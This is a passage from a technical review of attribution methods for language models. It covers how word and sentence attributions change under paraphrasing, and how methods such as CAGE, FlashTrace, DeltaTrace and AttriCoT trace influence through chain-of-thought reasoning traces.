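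Researchers should set the matching rules before they see any scores. They should also report how much of the attribution falls on unmatched words, because a rank correlation of 0.9 means little if it leaves out half of the question's attribution.

### Later studies of paraphrased text

Three studies from 2026 measured how attributions change when text is paraphrased. None used chain-of-thought prompting or measured the stability of gradient scores, so they cannot confirm or refute the 2023 result. They do show that scale-free measures can reveal large changes and that stability can be misleading.

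Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested GPT-2 on questions about short passages. They scored whole blocks of the prompt, such as an instruction, a passage or the question, instead of single tokens. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt, and compared scores only when the model's output stayed the same, so any change in the scores was a change in the explanation and not in the answer.

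They compared three methods. The first used attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different positions. The second removed each block in turn and recorded how much less probable the output became. The third was their own method, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), which is unrelated to the RISE measure used in deletion tests. It gives a block credit only for information that the rest of the prompt does not already contain, so an exact copy of another block should score zero.

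| Method | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Removing blocks is the steadiest method by rank correlation, but attention is the steadiest by overlap. The overlaps are also less impressive than they look. One typical prompt in the paper has only five blocks, so any two choices of five would be identical. Even with seven blocks, two random choices of five would overlap by 71% on average.

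The figures for the new method are hard to reconcile. Its overall rank correlation is 0.31, but a separate breakdown gives 0.74 for duplication, 0.69 for paraphrasing and 0.72 for reordering. The overall figure comes from 20 examples and the breakdown from all the validation examples, which may explain part of the gap. Neither is a reliable estimate of how much paraphrasing alone changes the scores.

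In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, removing blocks, the method with the highest rank correlation, gave the question 92% of the credit and almost none to the passages with the evidence. The question scored so high because the model could hardly produce the right output without it, whatever the passages contained. An attribution like this can stay the same through many rewordings and still reveal little about which evidence the model used. Gradient scores could have the same fault if, for example, they were always highest for the token just before the answer.

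Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, studied three smaller models that label film reviews as positive or negative. They used SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other words. They perturbed the reviews by giving each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a dictionary synonym.

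Sakib and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of scores and ignores their magnitude. For the five tokens of the coin question, it is 57 / √(55 × 66) = 0.95. They averaged it over pairs of reviews with the same label. The table shows their results on the SST-2 test set.

| Model | Original reviews | With synonyms | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
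| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | 0.0152 | 14% |
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | 0.0203 | 10% |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0047 | 0.0014 | 23% |

The similarity also fell in all nine other comparisons, which used the training reviews or a second dataset. For BERT on the SST-2 test set, the fall was statistically significant (*p* = 0.021).

Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrasing than those of the other two models. But DistilBERT's similarity fell the least in absolute terms and the most in relative terms, so this conclusion has the same scale problem. Even the relative fall means little, because the similarity was close to zero from the start. Using a scale-free measure for each pair does not solve the problem if the final comparison relies on absolute differences.

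The study is also limited as a test of rewording because it compares different reviews that share a label, rather than a review with its own paraphrase. One review may be positive because of the acting and another because of the music, so a low similarity need not be a fault. Sakib and colleagues also do not explain how they match words between reviews, and the similarity depends on that choice.

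The clearest evidence that paraphrasing can reorder an attribution comes from research on safety failures in long conversations. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a separate model to identify which of a user's messages, and which passages in them, led a chatbot to respond unsafely. They then paraphrased all the user's messages and left the chatbot's replies unchanged.

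The scores are F1, which combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. For whole messages, F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9, a drop of 15.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 21.5). For passages within messages, it fell only from 91.4 to 88.0, but the passage score is easier to keep high. In one subset of the test data, 82.4% of the characters counted as evidence, so selecting every character would have given an F1 of about 90.

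Paraphrasing changed the order of the messages considerably. Subramanian and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the original and paraphrased scores averaged only 0.419. A fall in F1 would not be enough to establish this, because the model selected every message with a score above 0.5. If paraphrasing lowered all the scores equally, some messages would drop below that threshold and F1 could fall while the order stayed the same.

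Part of this change may be specific to their model, which was trained on labelled conversations to recognise evidence and may depend on familiar phrasing. Gradient scores aren't trained this way, but they depend on wording in other ways. The result shows that the order can change a lot, but we can't infer from it how much the order would change for gradient scores.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the internal components that two models use to rate text under different wordings of the instructions. A stronger version of the test also renamed labels such as "Sentence:". The Jaccard index for the most important components stayed above 45% in every test, which means that two lists of equal length shared at least 62% of their components. The connections between the components changed more.

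*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found a similar partial overlap for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The sets of features for different phrasings overlapped far more than expected by chance, especially in the model's early layers. In 85% to 98% of comparisons, a feature also peaked on the same token. Much of a model's internal processing can therefore stay the same when a question is reworded, so a change in the word scores does not by itself show that the model solved the question differently.

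## What does the gradient miss when the answer passes through written reasoning?

A gradient taken at the answer token holds the reasoning trace fixed, so it measures each question token's direct effect on the answer but misses any influence the question has by changing the reasoning.

A token's total effect also includes its indirect effect, the part that comes from the model writing a different trace when the question is altered.

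The direct effect still includes some of the question's influence on the answer through the trace. The model's internal states at each position in the trace depend on the question as well as on the words written there. The gradient passes through these states and stops only where the model chooses a word.

Greedy decoding's choice of token has no useful derivative. Suppose that at one point in the trace the logit for "once" is 5.1 and the logit for "twice" is 5.0. A tiny change to the embedding of "not" might lower the logit for "once" to 5.09, but the model still outputs "once". If the embedding keeps moving, the output changes only when the two logits cross. The slope is undefined at that jump and zero on either side of it, so holding the trace fixed is correct for an infinitesimal change. A rewording is a much larger change and can take the model past several such jumps.

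### A toy model

Suppose a question contains the number *q*, the model writes a number *c* in its trace, and the answer combines the two:

answer = 0.1*q* + 0.9*c*, with *c* = 2*q*.

If *q* is 10, then *c* is 20 and the answer is 19. Raising *q* to 11 while the trace still contains 20 gives an answer of 19.1, so the direct effect is 0.1. If the model also updates the trace, *c* becomes 22 and the answer becomes 20.9, so the total effect is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. A gradient at the answer would be 0.1, about 5% of the total effect.

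The direct effect can also stay the same while the answer changes. Suppose a rewording leads the model to misread "twice" as "three times" and write *c* = 3*q*. The trace now contains 30 and the answer is 28. The total effect has risen from 1.9 to 2.8, but the score for *q*, which measures only the direct effect, is still 0.1.

This matters for the 2023 study because the score measures a different quantity under each of its two kinds of prompt. Under standard prompting, the model writes only a set phrase such as "The answer is" before it answers, so almost all of the question's effect is direct. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the score leaves out any effect that passes through the words of the trace. The question tokens' scores could therefore fall even if the question mattered just as much.

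The same mechanism can make the scores steadier across rewordings. If the model restates both versions of the coin question as "The coin was flipped by Dayton" in its trace and takes the answer from that sentence, the question tokens will have low direct effects in both versions. They could still have low direct effects if the rewording led the model to write "The coin was flipped by Dayton and Ray" and therefore answer incorrectly.

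### Direct and indirect effects in real models

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measured both effects for hints added to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They studied traces that did not mention the hint. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the trace the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they left out the hint but inserted the trace the model had written with it. Each time, they recorded the change in the probability of B.

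With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two datasets and smaller for Gemma-3-4B on two. A score computed with the trace held fixed would therefore have missed a substantial part of the hint's influence in many of these tests. The effect sizes may not carry over to rewordings, because a hint adds evidence for one answer, which a rewording should not do.

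The two effects can also have opposite signs. When the hint appeared as metadata, the indirect effect was negative for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. The trace the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely, so a positive direct effect would have overstated the hint's total influence. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in the toy model, but they don't necessarily do so in a language model, because a hint's effect can depend on which trace accompanies it.

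A step or a word can influence the outcome and still have a total effect of zero, because opposing effects can cancel completely. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes an imaginary AI agent that retrieves a value of 0 or 1 and then runs a tool. The tool copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. When the tool reverses the value, the average is one half whatever the agent retrieved, so the retrieval has no total effect. But it does have a direct effect, because changing the retrieved value while holding the tool's value fixed would change the average.

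One drawback of holding the later steps fixed is that it can create combinations the system would rarely produce. In Mahale's example, if the retrieved value changes, the tool step has only a 10% chance of producing its original value. The old trace usually still fits a good rewording of the question, so this matters much more when the edit changes a fact. For example, a trace that says only Dayton flipped the coin makes little sense after a question in which Ray flips it too.

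### Absorption by the trace

Some attribution methods divide a fixed total among all the tokens before the answer, so the more the reasoning trace receives, the less is left for the question. This concentration of attribution on the trace is called absorption. AttnLRP (attention-aware layer-wise relevance propagation) is one method with a fixed total. It passes the output's value backward through the model, layer by layer. This resembles computing a gradient, but AttnLRP uses special rules for operations such as attention to keep the total constant.

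Pan and colleagues tested AttnLRP on a multi-hop retrieval task from RULER, a benchmark that hides facts in long texts. The model must follow a chain of assignments, such as one variable set to a number and a second set equal to the first. Qwen3-8B answered correctly both directly and after written reasoning. As the reasoning trace grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of evidence tokens ranked in the top tenth of the input, called the recovery rate, fell from 26% to below 10%.

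The recovery rate depends only on how the input tokens rank against each other, so it would not have changed if the trace had lowered all their scores without reordering them. The ranking must have become worse too. A random ranking would recover 10% of the evidence on average, so the method did no better than chance once the trace was long.

However, according to the paper's appendix, Pan and colleagues used only one example, and the recovery figures come from a method that masks parts of the input, not from AttnLRP as the main text implies. Ye and colleagues also found that the share of attribution assigned to the reasoning trace depends heavily on the method, and gradient scores have no fixed total from which to calculate a share.

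Absorption is not an error if the aim is to measure direct effects. Once the trace contains "it must be tails up", the answer depends mainly on those words. The scores mislead only if a reader takes them to measure the question's whole influence.

### Passing influence back through the trace

One fix is to attribute the answer to the trace, attribute the trace to the question, and combine the results. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposed a general version, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which usually works on whole sentences.

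CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence in the prompt or the trace. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. It then follows every path from the answer back to the prompt, multiplies the influences along each path, and adds the products.

The table shows invented influences for the coin question, using the one-sentence reasoning trace "Only Dayton flipped the coin, so it is tails up."

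| | "Dayton flips the coin" | "Ray does not flip the coin" | Trace sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the trace sentence | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| Direct influence on the answer | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Influence on the answer after following the paths | 0.63 | 0.37 | – |

The sentence about Dayton has no direct influence on the answer, but it receives 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 through the trace. Ray's sentence receives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37. For a longer trace, CAGE collects the direct influences in a matrix *A* and sums all the paths at once:

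*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because later sentences cannot influence earlier ones.

CAGE gives each input's share of the total attribution, which doesn't measure how strongly the answer depends on that input. In the toy model, *q* is the only input, so its share would be 1 however strongly the answer depended on it. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes any sentence that counts against the answer.

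CAGE may or may not use gradients, depending on the method that supplies the scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* tested two methods based on integrated gradients and three that perturb the input. CAGE improved both deletion measures, RISE and MAS, in all 120 comparisons, although some gains were tiny and they were usually smaller for the gradient-based methods. For Qwen3-8B on MoreHopQA, whose questions require several facts, CAGE lowered RISE (lower is better) from 0.395 to 0.361 for integrated gradients and from 0.305 to 0.230 for masking one sentence at a time. Masking sentences without CAGE therefore did better than integrated gradients with it, but RISE also masks sentences, which may favour that method.

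Another test used word problems with irrelevant sentences added. A necessary sentence counted as covered if its share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. The three losses were small and involved the methods based on integrated gradients. On Qwen3-8B, coverage rose from 23% to 43% with sentence masking but stayed at 58% with integrated gradients. The case for following paths is therefore weaker for gradient scores than for perturbation scores.

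VTRACE, the method introduced in *Tracing the Evidence*, applies the same idea to models that reason about images, but at the level of single tokens. It estimates one token's influence on another without gradients, using the attention weights and how closely the information from the earlier token matches the update at the later one. It then sums the influence over all paths, giving longer paths less weight.

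In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap in a picture divided into 176 patches. The cap ranked 164th by direct attribution and 51st when the researchers followed only the strongest path. It ranked 2nd when they added up all the paths, because many weak paths led through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Across six benchmarks, leaving out the indirect paths worsened VTRACE's average deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273.

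### FlashTrace

Scoring every token of a long trace separately is slow. Pan and colleagues proposed FlashTrace, which saves time by treating a whole span of text as one target and uses no gradients.

In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, attention lets token *i* collect information from an earlier token *j*. The contribution is a vector *v*ⱼ multiplied by an attention weight *a*ᵢⱼ. FlashTrace compares each contribution *z* with the vector *y* at the target and asks how much shorter *y* would be without it:

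proximity = max(0, ‖*y*‖₁ − ‖*y* − *z*‖₁).

For *y* = (3, 1) and *z* = (2, 0), removing the contribution *z* reduces the length of *y* from 4 to 2, so the proximity is 2. If removing *z* would make *y* longer, the proximity is zero.

To explain a span of many tokens, FlashTrace adds up their vectors and the contributions to them. A source token's vector *v*ⱼ is the same for every target token, so its total contribution is *v*ⱼ times the sum of the attention weights. FlashTrace therefore computes the vector once per source token rather than once per pair of tokens. However, contributions with opposite directions can partly cancel in the sum.

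A second step deals with absorption. The first pass explains the answer and gives each trace token a score. The next pass, called a hop, explains the trace itself and gives more weight to the trace tokens with higher scores. The process can repeat. If **w**₀, **w**₁ and **w**₂ are the scores of the input tokens in successive passes, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of attribution that went to the trace in the first two, the final scores are

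**w** = **w**₀ + ρ₀**w**₁ + ρ₀ρ₁**w**₂ + …

Suppose "flips" scores 0.02 in the first pass, while the trace receives 0.90 of the attribution. If "flips" scores 0.30 when FlashTrace computes attributions for the trace, the word's final score after one hop is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.29.

Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with AttnLRP, Information Flow Routes and several perturbation methods. Information Flow Routes uses the same proximity measure as FlashTrace but explains one token at a time. FlashTrace had the best RISE score on nearly all of the 11 retrieval and question-answering tasks. It did worse than Information Flow Routes on one of the variable-tracking tasks, 0.110 to 0.102. On MAS, which also accounts for the size of the attribution scores, Information Flow Routes did better than FlashTrace on six of the 11 tasks.

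The hops may have contributed little to this. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace had a RISE of 0.127 and a MAS of 0.209 with no hops, and 0.128 and 0.205 with one. Further hops made both slightly worse. These figures do not support Pan and colleagues' claim that one hop significantly improves faithfulness. Information Flow Routes scored 0.146 and 0.228 on the same dataset, so most of FlashTrace's advantage there seems to come from treating the answer as one span.

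FlashTrace can also miss evidence spread over many tokens, because each token's score may be too low to stand out, and it sometimes gives formatting or connecting words more attribution than their meaning justifies. Pan and colleagues add that the scores measure how much information a token contributes, which is not necessarily its causal effect.

### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace avoids absorption by scoring only the prompt. It takes a fixed response, usually the trace and the answer together, and measures how much less probable that response becomes when an end-of-text token replaces each prompt token under study. The trace is identical in both runs, so its tokens score zero and the entire difference is attributed to the prompt.

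DeltaTrace divides this difference using secant slopes between the two runs instead of a gradient's tangent slopes. Suppose an internal value *a* is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. The next step squares *a*, and the final score is twice that square. The score rises from 2 to 18, a difference of 16.

| | Slope of the squaring step | Slope of the doubling step | Change in *a* | Contribution |
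|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at *a* = 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Secant from *a* = 1 to *a* = 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Only the secant gives the correct difference. DeltaTrace's backward pass has the same structure as a gradient's, but it uses actual derivatives only where a value is the same in both runs. Unlike CAGE and FlashTrace, DeltaTrace keeps negative scores, so a word can count against the response.

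When the whole response is explained, the scores measure each word's effect on the trace as well as on the final answer. Suppose masking the coin question lowers the log-probability of the trace by 6.0 and that of the final "no" by 0.4. About 94% of the total drop then comes from the wording of the trace. A high score for "flips" could mean mainly that the word made a particular phrasing more likely, not that it made "no" more likely.

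Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace with Qwen3-8B on 13 tasks. It had the lowest (best) RISE on ten and the lowest MAS on eleven. Its largest gain over FlashTrace was on competition mathematics, where its RISE was 0.232 against FlashTrace's 0.349. Six of the tasks asked for several planted numbers at once. When the numbers had different labels, DeltaTrace had a worse RISE than FlashTrace, and the gap grew with the number of labels, from 0.072 against 0.068 for two to 0.429 against 0.352 for eight. When all the numbers shared one label, DeltaTrace did better, with 0.116 against 0.183 for eight numbers.

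The same paper retested the older methods on Pan and colleagues' released examples and got very different results for variable tracking. The table gives the recovery rates for two tasks where both papers selected the top 10% of tokens.

| Task | Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parallel chains of two steps | Information Flow Routes | 13.6% | 81.2% |
| | AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% |
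| | FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| One chain of four steps | Information Flow Routes | 25.3% | 70.1% |
| | AttnLRP | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| | FlashTrace | 75.5% | 68.3% |

Pan and colleagues ranked all the input tokens, whereas Liang and colleagues ranked only those in the passage containing the assignments, so the instructions and the question may have taken many of the top places in the original test. FlashTrace also used three hops in the retest instead of one, but this cannot explain the change for the other methods.

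Within the passage, AttnLRP found most of the evidence even though the model had written out its reasoning. So most of the attribution can go to the reasoning trace without ruining the ranking of the relevant input tokens. Researchers who only rank the words of a question against each other may not need to trace attribution back through the reasoning.

### The cost of long traces

Integrated gradients can take over ten hours on a response of 5,000 tokens, while Information Flow Routes took over 38 minutes and FlashTrace under 20 seconds. The slower methods ran separately for each token of the response. If only the prompt tokens need scores, a gradient method can instead use one set of runs on the summed log-probability of the response. This gives the same result as adding up the scores for each token, although it may still require a lot of memory.

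Following paths in full detail requires a separate score for every trace token. Pan and colleagues tried this on MoreHopQA with Information Flow Routes, which took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace. Its RISE score, a measure of faithfulness where lower is better, was 0.116, about a tenth lower than FlashTrace's 0.128.

On 16 examples, DeltaTrace and one-hop FlashTrace took about the same time, 11.4 and 12.2 seconds in total, with peak memory of 18.8 and 21.5 gigabytes. VTRACE takes about a quarter of a second for a typical response because it builds its matrix once and reuses it for every target. At around 3,000 tokens, it used 31 gigabytes of memory, while AttnLRP used 87.

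### Why a fixed response is not enough

CAGE, FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and VTRACE explain a response that the model has already written. They can show that the trace depends on a word in the question, but not what the model would have written without that word. Wei and colleagues' 2026 method also works on a fixed trace. They chose this restriction deliberately and note that measuring effects on the range of possible traces requires resampling.

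The probability of an answer is an average over all the traces that the model might write:

*P*(no | question) = Σ *P*(trace | question) × *P*(no | question, trace).

A direct effect changes only the last factor. Suppose that the model writes one of two traces for the coin question.

| Trace | Probability, original | Probability, reworded | Chance of "no" after this trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts one flip | 80% | 40% | 95% |
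| Counts two flips | 20% | 60% | 5% |

The chance of "no" after each trace is the same for both wordings, so the direct effect of rewording is zero. But the overall probability of "no" falls from 77% to 41%, because the model miscounts the flips more often after the rewording.

A method that scores the whole of a fixed response would detect that the rewording matters, because the trace that counts one flip has become half as probable, though it could not tell whether the answer is likely to change. If the new traces tracked the coin from heads to tails instead of miscounting the flips, the original trace would become less probable by the same amount, but the answer would nearly always remain "no".

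Sampling does provide a derivative for the missing part, because the probability of a trace changes smoothly even though the chosen words do not. The gradient of the overall probability of "no" is the average, over sampled traces, of

∇*P*(no | trace) + *P*(no | trace) × ∇log *P*(trace),

where every probability also depends on the question. The term on the left is the direct effect. The term on the right is the indirect effect, and estimating it requires a range of traces, including some that lead to other answers. A single response cannot supply them.

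A simpler way to test a rewording is to generate new traces from both versions and compare the answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) does this within a trace by resampling everything from a given sentence onward and measuring how the distribution of answers changes. It also found that reasoning models often regenerate a removed idea later in the trace, so removing a sentence once can understate the importance of its content.

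The comparison should use many traces from each version of the question. Mahale gives an example of what can go wrong when a single original run is the reference and every later step is resampled. A step with no connection to the outcome has exactly the same measured effect as the decisive retrieval, because resampling that step also resamples the retrieval. If researchers compare two large sets of traces instead, an irrelevant change to the question will leave the average unchanged. Using the same random numbers for both versions can reduce the noise further, but this works less well once the two texts diverge.

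Resampling takes a lot of compute. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used 100 sampled continuations in its tests of a distilled reasoning model. With traces of 5,000 tokens, comparing two wordings at 100 samples each would take a million tokens, and deleting each word of a 30-word question in turn would take over 15 million. If the model answers "no" about half the time, 100 samples per wording give a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the difference in that rate between two wordings, so an effect of less than about 14 points would be hard to detect.

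To save compute, one can use a fixed-response method to choose a few words and resample only for those. The shortlist could still omit an important word if it mainly influences traces the model did not happen to write.

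## Which words and steps drive the answer?

The answer seems to depend most on numbers and calculations when the reasoning trace is held fixed. When the model can write new continuations, the most influential sentences tend to be decisions about what to try next. Both findings come from tests of open models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics.

### Altered worked examples

Before models reasoned by default, researchers altered the worked examples in chain-of-thought prompts to find which content affects the answer. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote eight examples of school word problems so that the reasoning was invalid. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct reasoning adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, which leaves 39. The invalid version finds that the sister has 10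 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

The table gives the accuracy of InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, on 800 GSM8K problems.

| Worked examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Correct reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning about the right situation | 39.5% |
| Numbers in the wrong order | 35.8% |
| Text in the wrong order | 25.8% |
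| Numbers unrelated to the question | 27.5% |
| Text unrelated to the question | 32.8% |
| Numbers and text both in the wrong order | 23.1% |
| Numbers and text both unrelated | 11.0% |

When prompted with invalid reasoning, the model kept 81% of its chain-of-thought accuracy. The 80 to 90% figure cited in the 2023 saliency study comes from this result, but it is a share of total accuracy, not of the improvement. Chain-of-thought prompting added 33.1 points with correct reasoning and 24.1 with invalid reasoning, so about 73% of the improvement remained.

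The model did not copy the bad logic in its prompt, since its reasoning was nearly always valid when its answer was right. But when the prompt contained unrelated numbers and text, the model copied that irrelevance, and 15 of the 20 traces that Wang and colleagues inspected were about something other than the question.

Relevance may matter less than the table suggests, because unrelated numbers also made the answers in the examples wrong. For instance, the answer to Leah's problem became 21 instead of 39. Unrelated text left the answers in the examples correct, but accuracy still fell by 15.7 points.

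The nine-point loss from invalid reasoning understates how many answers changed between right and wrong. On 196 of the 800 problems, almost a quarter, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer, and in 62 of those cases it was the prompt with invalid reasoning.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, found that PaLM-62B, a Google model, showed a similar tolerance for errors in its examples. Its GSM8K accuracy was 27.4% with normal examples, 25.7% with Greek letters in place of the numbers, and 24.4% with false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7. Accuracy was 10.0% with equations alone, no better than with examples that gave only answers.

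False content did much more harm on a sports task, in which the model judged whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" was plausible. The worked examples named the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put a wrong sport in the examples, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. The answer depends on whether the two sports match, so a false sport probably taught the model the wrong rule. In a follow-up, *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (2023), Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that worked steps may convey what the task is more than how to solve it.

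Models with more training in reasoning depend less on the examples in the prompt. Flan-PaLM had been trained on step-by-step solutions to similar problems. Wang and colleagues found that it solved 63.8% of the GSM8K problems with correct examples and 64.5% with unrelated ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) added noise to the examples for Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found little loss of accuracy in most settings, perhaps because the models ignored the examples.

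Models can also tolerate errors in the traces they learn from. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model trained on traces with 70% of the digits corrupted averaged 62%, only 4.3% below a model trained on correct traces. With every digit corrupted, the average fell to 2.7%.

None of these experiments shows which parts of a model's own trace determine its answer, though some parts clearly do not. In an example from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model used the wrong number in one step and then multiplied the result by zero, so the mistake did not affect the answer.

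### Three measures of a sentence's influence

*Thought Anchors* looked for the influential sentences in 20 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which averaged 144 sentences each. The traces included one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, calculating, recalling a fact, or expressing uncertainty, which includes backtracking.

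The main method is resampling. The researchers generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, and compared the final answers. A continuation from before the sentence may start by restating the same idea, so they kept only those that started with something different in meaning. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D* = Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)),

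where *P*(*a*) is the share of continuations that reach answer *a* after a different sentence, and *Q*(*a*) is the share after the original one. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and the model reaches the correct one 30% of the time after a different sentence and 80% of the time after the original. Then *D* = 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58.

Planning and uncertainty had more influence than calculation or recalled facts by this measure. Calculations had the most influence in an older test, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately.

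The two tests can disagree, as in a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading zero does not count. In its 13th sentence, it began converting the number to decimal instead. That sentence made the continuations much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. Forcing an immediate answer misses this effect because the model has chosen the calculation but not yet done it.

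Another method uses attention, which a Transformer computes in many parallel units called heads. Some of these, called "receiver heads", concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The researchers identified them and averaged the attention that each sentence received through them from sentences at least four places later. Sentences about planning, uncertainty and self-checking received the most attention, and calculations received very little. Disabling receiver heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads.

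The receiver heads tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. Much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads, since randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45. The scores also depend on a sentence's position in the trace.

The third method, masking, keeps the text fixed and blocks all attention to one sentence. The resulting change in the model's token probabilities at each later sentence measures the masked sentence's direct effect on it. In the base-16 example, masking linked the sentence that starts a recheck of the answer 20 to the later sentence that states a conflict with 19. Blocking attention can put the model in a state unlike any in normal operation, which makes large effects harder to interpret.

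### Removing one unit at a time

AttriCoT, the 2026 method by Wei and colleagues, also measures direct effects in a fixed trace. It deletes one unit at a time, usually a sentence or a step, and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. If the question and trace have 100 units in total, the model runs only about 100 times and generates no new text.

AttriCoT then fits a linear model for each output unit *t*:

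log-probability of unit *t* ≈ *c* + Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*m*ᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if earlier unit *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and *s*ᵢ is that unit's importance score. With single deletions and no penalty on large scores, the fit is exact, and each score is simply the fall in log-probability. If deleting "Ray does not flip the coin" lowers the log-probability of "no" from −0.1 to −0.9, the sentence scores 0.8.

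Single deletions miss repeated information. Suppose two sentences both say that only Dayton flipped the coin, and the log-probability falls by 1 only when both are deleted. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. If the data also include a case with both deleted, each sentence scores 0.5 in the linear model.

A version called AttriCoT-2x therefore also deletes random pairs of units and doubles the number of runs, but it improved the results by only about 1% or less. This is probably because 100 random pairs cover just 2% of the possible pairs among 100 units, so the test would miss most repeated facts.

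Wei and colleagues evaluated AttriCoT on Qwen3-8B and three models distilled from DeepSeek reasoning models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Their deletion test removed up to 20% of the earlier units and measured the area under the curve of lost log-probability, where a larger area is better. They compared AttriCoT with the masking method from *Thought Anchors* and with prompts that asked a language model to rank the units. For each model, the table gives AttriCoT's improvement over the better version of the masking method and over the best prompt.

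| Dataset | Content | Gain over masking | Gain over best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school word problems | 3–19% | 41–131% |
| MATH-500 | harder mathematics | 10–17% | 46–87% |
| MMLU-Pro | questions from 14 fields | 9–16% | 48–114% |
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level science | 12–21% | 40–118% |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | −0.2 to 4% | 31–107% |

The paper's summary reports a gain over masking on GSM8K of up to 15 to 30%, but its detailed results show gains of 3 to 19% over the better version of the masking method and 19 to 69% over the weaker one. Even the smaller gains may overstate AttriCoT's advantage, because the test deletes units and measures log-probability, as AttriCoT does to compute its scores. The masking method instead blocks attention and measures changes across all possible next tokens. This overlap between AttriCoT and the test does not as easily explain the poor results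 for prompting, which suggest that language models are bad at judging which steps a trace depended on.

Like CAGE, AttriCoT scores the influence of every earlier unit on every later one, so it can also show how influence changes along a trace. In all four models, the question's influence was highest at the start, then declined before rising to a second peak between the middle and about four-fifths of the way through. The second peak came later on harder tasks such as ZebraLogic. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have found, but have not tested this. If they are right, a rewording could affect a trace both when the model first interprets the question and when it checks its answer.

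Steps had more influence on later steps in the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-14B models than in the two models based on Qwen3. In the first two models, this influence fell near the end of the trace on GSM8K but rose there on MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic.

### Tokens that survive compression

Long traces are expensive, which gives researchers a practical reason to find the tokens a model can do without. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, proposed MIST, which scores each token of a trace in two ways:

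- Necessity is the fall in the correct answer's log-probability when the token's internal state is set to zero.
- Sufficiency is the rise in that log-probability when the model has no trace but receives the token's internal state at its last position.

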